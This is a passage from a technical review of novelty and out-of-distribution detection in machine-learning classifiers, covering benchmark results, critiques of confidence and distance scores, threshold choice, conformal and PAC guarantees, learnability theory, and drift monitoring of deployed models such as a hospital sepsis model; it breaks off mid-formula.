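| Softmax confidence | 0.675 |
| Isolation forest | 0.510 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.441 |

The isolation forest was about as good as guessing. The local outlier factor was worse than guessing, because it tended to score novel images as slightly more ordinary than known ones.

Garrepalli also estimated how much a better score could help. He trained an "oracle" classifier on labelled examples of both known and novel images, giving it only the network's features, and it scored 0.803. When the network had trained on all 100 classes, the oracle still scored only 0.822, so the small images or the design of the network must have limited the result too. Better features mattered more on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. With six classes known, the maximum logit scored 0.776, an oracle using the same features scored 0.905,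 and an oracle using features from all ten classes scored 0.987.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest because later benchmarks use larger images and more careful procedures. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) evaluated nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They point out that several earlier papers had tuned their methods on the test images. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the training outliers even belonged to the same categories as the "novel" test images, which turned the problem into ordinary classification. The newer version keeps these categories separate.

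OpenOOD divides novel images into near ones, which are hard to detect, and far ones, which are easier. With CIFAR-10 as the known data, other everyday objects are near and handwritten digits are far. For ImageNet, it classed each set of novel images as near or far by how well the detectors did on it, so the grouping itself creates some of the gap between near and far results. No method was best on every data set, but training on artificially varied images helped in both the standard tests and a harder "full-spectrum" version.

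The full-spectrum tests add altered images of known classes, such as a blurry photo of a dog, which the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues found this to be a significant challenge for all current approaches. A detector that flags anything unusual can do well on the standard tests but raise a false alarm whenever a camera is out of focus.

More recent results are higher but far from perfect. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that compiles benchmark results, listed a best AUROC of 0.853 on near images for a 200-class version of ImageNet. That result came from *RankOOD* (2026), which uses rankings of the classes and compares its method with 35 others. The best result on far images was 0.939, from an older method, ASH. Wizwand lists the same two numbers for a different data set, TinyImageNet, so they need checking against the original papers. If they are right, and the novelty scores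 of familiar and novel images follow bell curves of equal width, they correspond to equal error rates of about 23% and 14%. The insect classifier's rate of 20%, which Dietterich considered unacceptable, lies between them.

### The familiarity hypothesis

The maximum logit detects novelty better than distance on learned features does. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) explains this by proposing that the maximum logit works mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features, and hardly at all by detecting new ones. Training teaches a network to respond to the patterns that distinguish its known classes. A novel object contains fewer of these patterns, so it activates fewer features and produces lower logits. In one of the paper's networks, an image of a known class activated about ten features above a certain level, compared with about six for an image of a novel class.

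This also explains why distance fails as a measure of novelty. Training moves the known classes away from the centre of the feature space into separate clusters. Most novel images stay near the centre and others land among the known clusters, so they are rarely outliers in the usual sense.

To test the hypothesis, Dietterich and Guyer needed to know which features responded to the object and which to the background. They trained a classifier on eight kinds of object, including dogs, boats and trains, and used photographs in which people had outlined the object.

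1. They blurred the object strongly, left the rest of the picture alone, and ran both versions through the network.
2. They compared the activations. A feature that became weaker was responding to something present on the object, and one that became stronger was responding to its absence.
3. They multiplied each feature's activation by its weight in the logit, which gives its contribution to the score.
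4. They took 857 images of seven novel kinds of object, such as cats and buses, and measured how far each contribution fell below its average for known objects.

In the image scored as most novel, features that normally respond to the object and raise the logit accounted for a drop of 6.2. Features that signal an absence and lower the logit accounted for 1.1, and the other two combinations together accounted for less than 0.2. Across all the novel images, the first group accounted for nearly all of the variation in the score. The blurring did not remove the object's outline, so the experiment may have missed features that respond only to shape.

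The hypothesis implies two kinds of failure. Suppose an elephant's logit is the sum of 3 for the trunk, 3 for the ears and 2 for the legs, and the system flags anything below 5 as novel. An elephant with wings still scores 8, because the network has no feature for wings on an elephant, so the system accepts it as ordinary. If a tree hides a normal elephant's head, the logit drops to 2 and the system raises a false alarm. The winged elephant is a thought experiment from Dietterich's 2024 talk, but he and Guyer used their blurred pictures to test the effect of hiding an object. The AUROC for distinguishing known objects from novel ones was 0.67, and it fell to 0.54 when they blurred only the known objects.

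A novel object can also go undetected when it appears beside a familiar one, because the familiar object activates all the usual features. For example, a self-driving car could miss a strange vehicle next to an ordinary bus. Dietterich and Guyer suggest detecting the objects first and scoring each one separately, although the object detector must then detect something it was never trained to find.

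They also predicted that the Mahalanobis method would do badly, because it uses the same measure of distance for every class and so includes features that are irrelevant to the class in question. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.597 against 0.883 for the maximum logit, and on the harder of two ImageNet tests it scored 0.515 against 0.732. These results agree with the hypothesis but are weaker evidence than the blurring experiment, since a distance-based method could do badly for other reasons.

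Their most useful prediction was that training on additional classes would help. With ten known and ten novel classes from CIFAR-100, the maximum logit scored 0.757. Adding the other 80 classes to the training data raised this to 0.886, even though the score still used only the logits of the ten known classes. The distance-based Mahalanobis method hardly benefited, scoring 0.588 after the same training.

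### Do these scores answer the right question?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) is more pessimistic. We want to know whether an input comes from a different distribution. Distance methods measure whether its features are far from those in the training data, and confidence methods measure whether the classifier is unsure which known label to choose. The paper argues that these are different questions, and that training only on known classes gives a network no reason to learn to recognise inputs from a different distribution. It supports this with four claims.

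First, novel and known inputs can have the same features. Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. Its training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis method scored 0.537. For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they used an oracle like Garrepalli's and found that it also could not clearly separate the hardest novel images from known ones. They call the remaining error irreducible. That is slightly too strong, because their oracle could only draw a linear boundary, and a more flexible one might have done better with the same features.

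Their second claim is that irrelevant features obscure useful ones. When they restricted the Mahalanobis method to the directions that best separated known from novel images, its AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But a developer cannot choose these directions without examples of the novel images, and the best directions for one kind of novelty worsened detection of other kinds. This fits Dietterich and Guyer's explanation for the method's poor results.

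Known inputs can also look novel. Many ImageNet photographs contain several labelled things, such as a desk and a keyboard, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues found that confidence-based scores distinguished these photographs from novel ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. *Machine Learning Methods for Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2021) similarly distinguishes inputs whose class was absent from training from inputs with ambiguous features and inputs in regions with unreliable labels or little training data. Any of these can cause low confidence.

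The fourth claim is that networks are often confident about novel inputs. Pictures of striped patterns, for instance, were about as likely to produce a confident label as real ImageNet objects. The table gives the share of novel images that some of the networks failed to flag when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images. "Novel objects" come from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

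| Network | Novel objects, softmax | Novel objects, maximum logit | Textures, softmax | Textures, maximum logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 85% | 71% | 57% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 80% | 66% | 54% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 70% | 71% | 55% | 47% |
| ViT-L/14 CLIP | 69% | 69% | 54% | 44% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56% | 45% | 48% | 34% |

Softmax confidence missed an average of 66.5% of novel images across 14 networks and three sets of such images. Researchers call this miss rate FPR@95. Zhang and colleagues instead count novel images as the positive cases, so their FPR@95 is the share of ordinary images flagged when the detector catches 95% of novel ones.

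### Why the usual improvements fall short

Li and colleagues then consider combining distance with confidence as a remedy. This helped on textures for some networks but gave no consistent advantage elsewhere. If a dog and a cat have the same features, each score is the same for both animals, so adding the scores together does not separate them.

Outlier exposure adds foreign examples to the training data and minimises

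average loss on known examples + α × average loss on outliers,

where the "correct" answer for an outlier is an equal probability for every known class. With ten classes, the network should give each one 10%. In their experiment, this improved detection on most sets of novel images, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers used in training. It also made the network worse at its main job. On altered images of known classes, accuracy fell by more than 10% compared with ordinary training. A network that has learned to be unsure about a wide range of unfamiliar pictures is also likely to be unsure about a noisy picture of a truck.

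A developer could instead add an "other" class. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and gave it cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Similarly, an "other" class of twigs would probably help the insect classifier reject stems but would do little to help it reject an unfamiliar mayfly.

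Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which model is right. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as ordinary data accumulate, even though the world still contains as many novel things. They trained a Bayesian final layer to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that more training data made it worse at detecting novelty. The experiment exaggerates the problem for full ensembles, because the training data largely determine a linear layer's predictions for all inputs, even novel ones. Deep networks that agree on every known image can still disagree on a novel one, such as a picture of a twig. But Abe and colleagues found little benefit from such differences in practice, and Dietterich and Guyer also expect only modest gains unless the ensemble's members learn different features.

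Larger models and broader training data help the most. In the table, ViT-G/14 DINOv2, which learned from an internet-scale collection of images, missed 45% of novel objects using the maximum logit, compared with 80% for ResNet-50. Yet even with this model's features, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score was well below the oracle. Some of the gains from pretraining may also come from familiarity with the test data. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for networks that had trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection from which the "novel" test images came.

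### When foreign data get a higher density

Generative models can score an input's novelty by estimating how probable it is under the training distribution. However, they sometimes assign a higher density to images from outside that distribution than to the images they trained on. Researchers disagree about why.

One explanation for novel inputs receiving high probability is that this can happen even with a perfect model. If black-and-white pictures have 1,000 pixels, each independently white with a probability of 0.6, the most probable picture is completely white. It is about 10⁷⁰ times as probable as any particular picture with 600 white pixels. But there are so many pictures with around 600 white pixels that a completely white one practically never occurs, and it would be abnormal if it did. Some researchers therefore propose testing whether an input is typical, for example by counting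 its white pixels. Li and colleagues reply that somebody has to choose what to count, and a different choice can give a different answer.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) argue in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the failures instead occur because the models estimate the densities wrongly. Li and colleagues describe one way this can happen, in which some models learn how neighbouring pixels relate but make little use of what the picture shows. The Diffusion Transformer, a generative model trained on ImageNet, failed badly at detecting pictures of textures as novel and often reconstructed them accurately from noisy versions, although it had never trained on them. It did reasonably well on photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist.

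Correcting the densities would not be enough, however. By Bayes' rule, the probability that x is foreign depends on the ratio

p(x | foreign) ÷ p(x),

and a model of ordinary data supplies only the denominator. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary data that follow a bell curve centred on 0 and foreign data that follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Using the true density of the ordinary data as the score gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the centre far below zero gives 0.92, because its density falls steadily towards the higher values where most foreign data lie. If the foreign data were centred on −2 instead, the same bad model would score 0.08.

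Novelty scores also depend on how much detail the model tracks. Li and colleagues imagine a data set with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. A model that tracks every breed could score each dog as about 100 times more unusual than each cat, which doesn't help someone looking for animals that are neither dogs nor cats.

A more basic limit is that no method can guarantee results better than chance without some assumption about what the foreign data are like, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove. This limit also applies to the methods Li and colleagues recommend developing, which would try to estimate directly how likely an input is to be foreign. Such methods would estimate the right quantity, but their estimates would depend on an assumption about data nobody has seen.

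### Detecting errors instead of novelty

One reply to the critique is that developers usually need to know whether the system's answer is wrong, and may not need to know whether the input is novel. In 2016, Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel introduced softmax confidence as a baseline for detecting both misclassified and novel inputs. Garrepalli notes that detectors generally struggle to tell these two apart, which lowers their scores on novelty benchmarks but may not matter much in use.

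Suppose a system processes 900 images of known classes and 100 novel ones, and mislabels 90 of the known ones. A confidence rule flags 60 of these errors, 50 of the novel images and 40 images that the system labelled correctly. The rule is a poor novelty detector, because only 50 of the 150 flagged images are novel. But the system's labels for those 50 are also wrong, so 110 of the flagged images are errors, and a person checking them would probably be satisfied with the rule.

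Li and colleagues partly accept this view. They say many users would rather have a model that copes with noisy images or a new hospital than one that merely flags them. The reply is limited, though, because the rule in the example still misses 50 novel images, and confident errors are often the most dangerous. The two kinds of error also need different repairs, since a badly lit stonefly needs a better photograph and a twig needs a new category.

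The other reply is that better features keep improving detection. Dietterich and Guyer improved it substantially by training on 80 extra classes, and Li and colleagues agree that extensive pretraining over many classes generally helps. Across 54 networks, they found that detection improved almost in line with ImageNet accuracy until that reached about 75%, after which the choice of pretraining data mattered more. Li and colleagues' argument shows that novelty scores come without a guarantee, but developers can still find them useful if they perform well in tests on realistic novelties.

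### Language models

There is less evidence for language models. Li and colleagues tested BART, a model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither, on two unfamiliar sets of sentence pairs. They again set the threshold to accept 95% of ordinary cases. Confidence-based scores failed to flag at least 95% of the pairs based on image captions and between 83% and 88% of the pairs based on questions about Wikipedia articles.

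The result on captions is less worrying than it looks. The same three labels apply to captions, so BART may well have answered many of the missed cases correctly, and those cases would not have needed flagging. A test of error detection would have had to report how often BART answered the missed cases incorrectly.

Results for newer models look better on narrower tasks. Wizwand's list from June 2026 includes baselines that use Gemma 2, a family of language models from Google, to detect requests outside what an assistant is meant to handle. Their AUROC was 0.866 on the CLINC150 data set and 0.980 on SNIPS. Here "novel" means outside a fixed list of requests, and the model's training data probably included similar sentences. The tests therefore measure whether a model can recognise the limits of a particular job, which are easier to define than the limits of its training data.

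## Setting the alarm threshold

In the design that Dietterich's group tested, the classifier labels only the inputs whose novelty score is below a threshold, and the system rejects the rest as novel.

The trade-off between false alarms and misses can be severe. Dietterich trained an isolation forest on examples of the letters A and B, then tested how well it could tell new As and Bs from the other 24 letters. Keeping misses below 5% of the novel letters required rejecting 50% of the As and Bs. Whether such a threshold is acceptable depends on how common novel inputs are and how much harm each kind of error does.

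### When novel inputs are rare

Take a much better detector, which catches 95% of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on only 5% of ordinary ones. If one input in 1,000 is novel, then 100,000 inputs include 100 novel ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 ordinary inputs, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are real, or fewer than 2 in 100. In general,

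share of alarms that are real = αd ÷ (αd + (1 − α)f),

where α is the share of inputs that are novel, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to drop below 0.1%.

The same detector would do well on the kicknet sample described earlier, in which 200 of the 1,000 objects were foreign. It would flag 190 of the foreign objects and 40 insects, so 83% of its alarms would be real. The AUROC does not depend on α, so a developer cannot work out from a benchmark score how many alarms will be false in use.

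### Weighing misses against false alarms

A mostly false set of alarms may still be worth having if a miss is expensive enough. Let p be the probability that an input with a given score is novel. Accepting the input has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and rejecting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, if rejecting a novel input costs nothing. The system should therefore reject the input when

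p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the system should reject anything with more than a 1% chance of being novel. By Bayes' rule, this is the same as rejecting an input with score s when

f_novel(s) ÷ f_ordinary(s) > (C_false ÷ C_miss) × (1 − α) ÷ α,

where f_novel and f_ordinary are the probability densities of the scores of novel and ordinary inputs.

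Suppose ordinary scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and novel scores with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The ratio on the left is then exp(2s − 2). If one input in 1,000 is novel, the best thresholds are as follows.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Threshold | Novel inputs missed | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 56% | 1.6% | 2.7% |
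| 1,000 | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | −0.15 | 1.6% | 56% | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same fairly good detector, with an AUROC of 0.92. In the last row, the policy with the lowest expected loss rejects more than half of all ordinary inputs. The letter detector's threshold can be justified in the same way. For every 1,000 inputs, one of them novel, it prevents an average of 0.95 misses and causes about 500 false alarms, so it is better than no detector only if a miss is more than about 526 times as bad as a false alarm.

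The formula is hard to apply because it needs α and the distribution of novel scores, and developers usually have no labelled examples of novel inputs. They do have ordinary examples, so earlier research controlled only the false-alarm rate, as Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2022) note in *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories*.

### Conformal p-values

Any novelty score can be turned into a test with a known false-alarm rate. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the standard way to do this. The developer trains the detector on some of the ordinary examples and sets aside n others, called the calibration set. When a new input arrives, the system calculates

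p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one) ÷ (n + 1).

If there are 99 calibration examples and two of them score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 3 ÷ 100, or 0.03. The system raises an alarm when the p-value is at or below a chosen level t.

An ordinary input comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, so its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The probability that it lands in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, and in general

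P(p-value ≤ t) ≤ t for an ordinary input.

This holds for any detector and any distribution of ordinary data. With n calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1 ÷ (n + 1), so a false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 examples.

The guarantee does not cover misses, because the argument for it involves only ordinary inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it. At t = 5%, that detector would flag 5% of ordinary inputs and 5% of novel ones, so it would miss 95% of the novel inputs. In the letter test, conformal prediction applied to the classifier's confidence did clearly worse than the isolation forest.

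The guarantee on false alarms holds only on average over the calibration sets a developer might have drawn. With 99 calibration examples and t = 5%, nearly one developer in ten would draw a set that gives a true false-alarm rate above 8%, and that rate would persist for as long as the set stayed in use. Bates and colleagues derive adjusted p-values that are valid for at least a fraction 1 − δ of calibration sets, where the developer chooses δ. This stronger guarantee sometimes means detecting fewer outliers.

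The calibration set also has to be free of novel examples. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) points out that a perfectly clean set is often hard to get, since a collection of legitimate bank transactions may include a few unnoticed frauds. Suppose 10 of the 99 calibration images of insects are really twigs, and that twigs always score higher than insects. At t = 5%, a new twig triggers an alarm only if it scores higher than at least six of those ten, so the system misses more than half of new twigs, whereas with a clean set it would catch them all.

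A developer who mainly worries that too many alarms will be false can control the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of m inputs. It sorts their p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most k × r ÷ m, and flags the first k inputs, where r is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues prove that this works with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets. This needed proof because the p-values all depend on the same calibration set, which invalidates some other ways of combining them.

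Detecting rare novelties still takes many calibration examples. To flag a single novel input among 1,000 with r = 10%, the procedure needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less, which requires at least 9,999 calibration examples. If 200 of the 1,000 inputs are novel and the procedure flags exactly those, the cut-off is 0.02, and 49 examples could be enough.

### Guaranteeing a detection rate

In safety-critical work, the developer usually cares more about misses than false alarms. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, found a way to limit misses without labelled novel examples. Their method uses a clean sample, which contains only known classes, and an unlabelled mixture in which a share α of the inputs is novel. For the insect classifier, the mixture could be the contents of real kicknets.

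Let F(x) be the cumulative distribution of the scores, meaning the share of inputs that score x or less. The mixture consists of ordinary and novel inputs, so

F_mixed = (1 − α) F_clean + α F_novel.

Rearranging gives

F_novel = (F_mixed − (1 − α) F_clean) ÷ α.

The developer can measure both distributions on the right, and F_novel, on the left, is the share of novel inputs that a threshold of x would miss. If α is 0.1 and, at some threshold, F_clean is 0.60 and F_mixed is 0.545, then F_novel is (0.545 − 0.9 × 0.60) ÷ 0.1, or 0.05. That threshold misses 5% of novel inputs and raises a false alarm on 40% of ordinary ones.

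Counting gives the same answer. Among 1,000 mixed inputs, 900 are ordinary and 100 are novel. Of the ordinary inputs, 60%, or 540, fall at or below the threshold. The total at or below it is 545, so five must be novel, and we can calculate this without identifying which five.

The full procedure has four steps.

1. Train a detector on the clean sample and score both samples.
2. Calculate F_clean and F_mixed at every observed score.
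3. Use the formula to estimate F_novel at each of these scores.
4. Choose the highest threshold at which the estimate is no more than q, the share of novel inputs one is willing to miss.

Choosing the highest threshold that meets the target keeps false alarms to a minimum. However, there is no guaranteed limit on the false alarm rate, and a poor detector will meet the target only by rejecting most ordinary inputs.

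### How much data the guarantee needs

Dividing by α magnifies sampling errors. If F_mixed in the example came out at 0.550 instead of 0.545, the estimated miss rate would double from 5% to 10%. Liu and colleagues prove that the true miss rate is at most q + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if each sample contains more than

n = ½ ln(2 ÷ (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1 ÷ ε)² × ((2 − α) ÷ α)²

examples. The proof uses a known limit on how far a measured cumulative distribution can stray from the true one, and applies it to both samples.

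With ε and δ both at 0.05, the formula gives about 7,900 examples per sample if half of the mixture is novel, 315,000 if a tenth is, and 35 million if a hundredth is. A developer with 10,000 examples in each sample and an α of 0.1 can get ε no lower than 0.28, so the highest detection rate the theorem can guarantee is 72%. When total data is limited and α is large, the 2022 paper recommends making the mixed sample larger than the clean one.

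The method does much better in practice than the theorem guarantees. In simulations, the researchers generated inputs with nine measurements each and shifted three or four of them in the novel inputs. They aimed for 95% detection, and the results below are averages over 100 runs of each test.

| Share of mixture that is novel | Examples per sample | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
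| 1% | 100 | 71.0% | 3.3% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 91.8% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 100 | 90.6% | 10.1% |
| 10% | 10,000 | 95.1% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 100 | 95.2% | 8.4% |
| 50% | 10,000 | 95.0% | 1.4% |

The results in the top row are poor because 100 inputs contain only about one novel example. The estimate of F_novel can also fall as the score rises, or become negative, which a real cumulative distribution cannot do. Correcting this did not help. With 10,000 examples and 10% novel inputs, the correction raised detection by about one percentage point but increased the false-alarm rate from 2.7% to 19.2%.

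The researchers also tested the method on standard data sets, treating some classes as novel. On six sets from a public repository, again with a 95% detection target, false-alarm rates ranged from 3.6% to 26.9%, and detection came very close to the target on three of the larger sets. The method did worse on photographs. The test on Tiny ImageNet used 200 known classes, 800 novel ones and softmax confidence as the score. With a 98% detection target and a tenth of the mixture novel, the system detected 92.6% of the novel images and rejected 67.7% of the ordinary ones.

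### Knowing the share of novel inputs

This all assumes that the developer knows α. An overestimate is safe as long as novel inputs do not tend to score lower than ordinary ones, or more precisely, as long as F_clean is at least as high as F_mixed at every score. But an overestimate also causes more false alarms. If the developer in the earlier example believed α to be 0.15 instead of 0.1, the formula would give a miss rate of 23% at the threshold that actually misses 5%. The developer would then lower the threshold and reject more ordinary inputs. On the repository data, overstating α by no more than one percentage point increased detection by 1 to 5 points and the false-alarm rate by 1 to 33.6 points.

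Underestimating α is dangerous. With α set to 0.09, the estimated miss rate at the same threshold is slightly below zero, so the developer would raise the threshold and miss more cases than intended.

*(Some) Steps Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2021) explains that α, the fraction of inputs that are novel, cannot in general be identified from the mixture alone, and that under reasonable assumptions the data give a lower bound on it, whereas the guarantee needs an upper bound. This is because some novel inputs may get the same scores as ordinary ones. A mixture in which 10% of inputs are novel, but half of those look ordinary to the detector, has the same scores as a mixture with 5% novel inputs that all look strange.

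In 2022, Liu and colleagues compared nine ways of estimating α and found that several gave usable results, though without the guarantee. It is safer to use outside knowledge. For example, an entomologist could sort 200 objects from the kicknets. If 20 of them were foreign, α would be below about 14% with 95% confidence. This takes some expert time, but far less than labelling the whole mixture.

### Novelties that the mixture lacks

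The theorem assumes that future novel inputs come from the same distribution as the novel inputs in the mixture. Their proportion can change, so a threshold set on kicknets with many twigs remains valid for kicknets with few. But the 95% guarantee does not cover new kinds of novel input. If the novel inputs in the mixture were twigs and leaves, for example, it does not apply to an invasive mayfly that arrives the following year and resembles a local one. Liu and colleagues consider the theorem's assumption reasonable for insect surveys but not for adversarial settings, where an attacker can choose inputs that the detector scores as ordinary.

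The guarantee is also an average over all novel inputs. A detector can miss every member of a species that makes up 4% of the foreign objects in the mixture and still meet a 95% target. A developer who is worried about a particular kind of novel input should therefore collect examples of it and measure its detection rate separately.

### When detection is learnable at all

The method of Liu and colleagues needs a sample that already contains novel inputs. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), studied what is possible without one. A "situation" here means a distribution of ordinary inputs, a distribution of novel inputs, and the share of each in use. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if a single algorithm, trained only on labelled ordinary data, approaches the performance of the best rule its type of model allows as the data grow. It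 must do so in every situation in the set, at a rate that does not depend on the situation.

| Situations the algorithm must handle | Learnable? |
|---|---|
| All possible ones | No, except for trivial models |
| Some where novel and ordinary inputs can be identical | No, if the model could get either group entirely right on its own |
| All without such overlap, infinitely many possible inputs | No, for fully connected networks |
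| All without such overlap, finitely many possible inputs | Yes, for a large enough network |
| Novel inputs always at least a fixed distance from ordinary ones | Yes, for suitable models and a bounded range of inputs |

When known and novel inputs overlap, an algorithm can't reliably learn the best rule from the training data, because that rule depends on the share of novel inputs. If a 12 mm object could be either a known insect or a foreign one, the system should accept such objects when foreign ones are rare and reject them when foreign ones are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so the algorithm learns the same rule, which is wrong in one of them.

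Even when novel and ordinary inputs do not overlap, gaps in the data can make them hard to tell apart. An algorithm that has seen insects of 10 mm and 14 mm cannot tell whether a 12 mm object is an ordinary insect of a size it has not seen or something novel. More data will narrow the gaps, but novel inputs may lie in even smaller ones. If novel inputs are always some minimum distance from ordinary ones, enough data will make the gaps smaller than that distance. Fang and colleagues note that a nearest-neighbour detector then works. Digital images technically meet the condition of finitely many inputs, since each pixel has a limited number of values, but there are so many possible images that this helps little in practice.

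Developers have only a limited number of ordinary data sets, so Fang and colleagues also analyse that case. Detection is then learnable if and only if, for each ordinary distribution, some rule comes as close as required to the best performance on both ordinary inputs and every kind of novel input under consideration. This condition is again easier to meet for novelties that look very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits shown to a classifier of everyday objects. Fang and colleagues consider it an open question when novelties that resemble known classes can be detected.

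*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that similar impossibility results hold for the AUROC, which measures how well a detector ranks inputs. The ranking can therefore be unlearnable even when no threshold has to be fixed.

The strictness of the definition is easier to object to. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) lets the amount of data required depend on the situation, and several of the negative results then become positive. This is a theoretical improvement, but a developer who does not know what the novel inputs will look like still does not know how much data would be enough.

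The theorems show that no algorithm can learn from ordinary data alone to detect every kind of novelty. A particular detector may still work on a particular stream, such as one where the foreign objects are all twigs and leaves that look nothing like mayflies. The theorems are also consistent with the guarantee of Liu and colleagues, because their unlabelled mixture supplies the information about novel inputs that Fang and colleagues assume is missing.

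## Monitoring a deployed model over time

The University of Michigan's hospital used the widely adopted Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff about patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the model's alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's, with at most one alert per patient per day.

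| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

A novelty score for single inputs might not have flagged any of these patients, since fever and fast breathing are typical of the patients a sepsis model is built to detect. The change only becomes clear over many cases. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the share of patients with an alert stayed between 8.5% and 9.6%. One week after that case, the share was 10.6%, although the number of alerts had fallen slightly because the hospitals were emptying. Someone tracking the share across all 24 hospitals could have noticed the change at least a week before Michigan paused the model. But they would still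 have needed a week or more of unusual alerts to notice it, and a single hospital's figures are noisier.

The cause of the increase is less clear. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. One of these researchers chairs the hospital's AI committee. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and they point out that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average.

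The drop in patient numbers cannot fully explain the rise in the share of patients with alerts. If the hospitals had sent home 3,525 patients without alerts and kept everyone else, the share would have risen to 14%, but it reached 21%. The remaining 410 alerts a day must have come from patients who were sicker than usual or had a disease the model was not built for. Even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because many hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

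Comparing a model's current performance with its past performance also has a limit, because the past performance may have been poor. According to a press summary from the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, the same model missed 67% of sepsis cases at Michigan in 2018–2019 while sending alerts for 18% of patients. A monitor calibrated on those years would have treated this performance as normal.

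### When the true outcomes arrive

If someone eventually learns the right answer for each case, a monitor can track the errors directly. Suppose a model normally gets 5% of cases wrong, and its developer wants to know if the error rate rises to 15%. A single error is weak evidence of a rise, because the model makes one in every 20 cases on average even without a rise.

CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the evidence from successive cases. It keeps a running total S, which starts at zero, and updates it after each case:

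new S = max(0, old S + ln(p₁ ÷ p₀)),

where p₁ is the probability of the latest outcome at the higher error rate and p₀ is its probability at the normal one. Here an error adds ln(0.15 ÷ 0.05), or 1.10, and a correct answer subtracts 0.11. With an alarm threshold of 4.6, five errors within 12 cases are enough to raise an alarm.

S never drops below zero, so a long good record does not slow the response. However, S will eventually reach any threshold by chance, even if nothing has changed. CUSUM therefore guarantees that the average number of cases before a false alarm is at least eʰ, where h is the threshold. A threshold of 4.6 guarantees an average of only 100 cases, though the true average is higher. Guaranteeing 10,000 requires a threshold of 9.2, at which detecting the rise to 15% takes roughly 130 cases.

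A betting martingale instead limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe it as a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets that the model's expected loss is above a limit ε. After t cases, the gambler's wealth is

M = (1 + λ₁(z₁ − ε)) × (1 + λ₂(z₂ − ε)) × … × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)),

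where each loss z is between 0 and 1, and λ is the size of the bet, which the gambler must choose before seeing the outcome. If the expected loss never exceeds ε, each factor averages at most 1, so the gambler cannot expect to make a profit. Ville's inequality then gives

P(M ever reaches 1 ÷ α) ≤ α.

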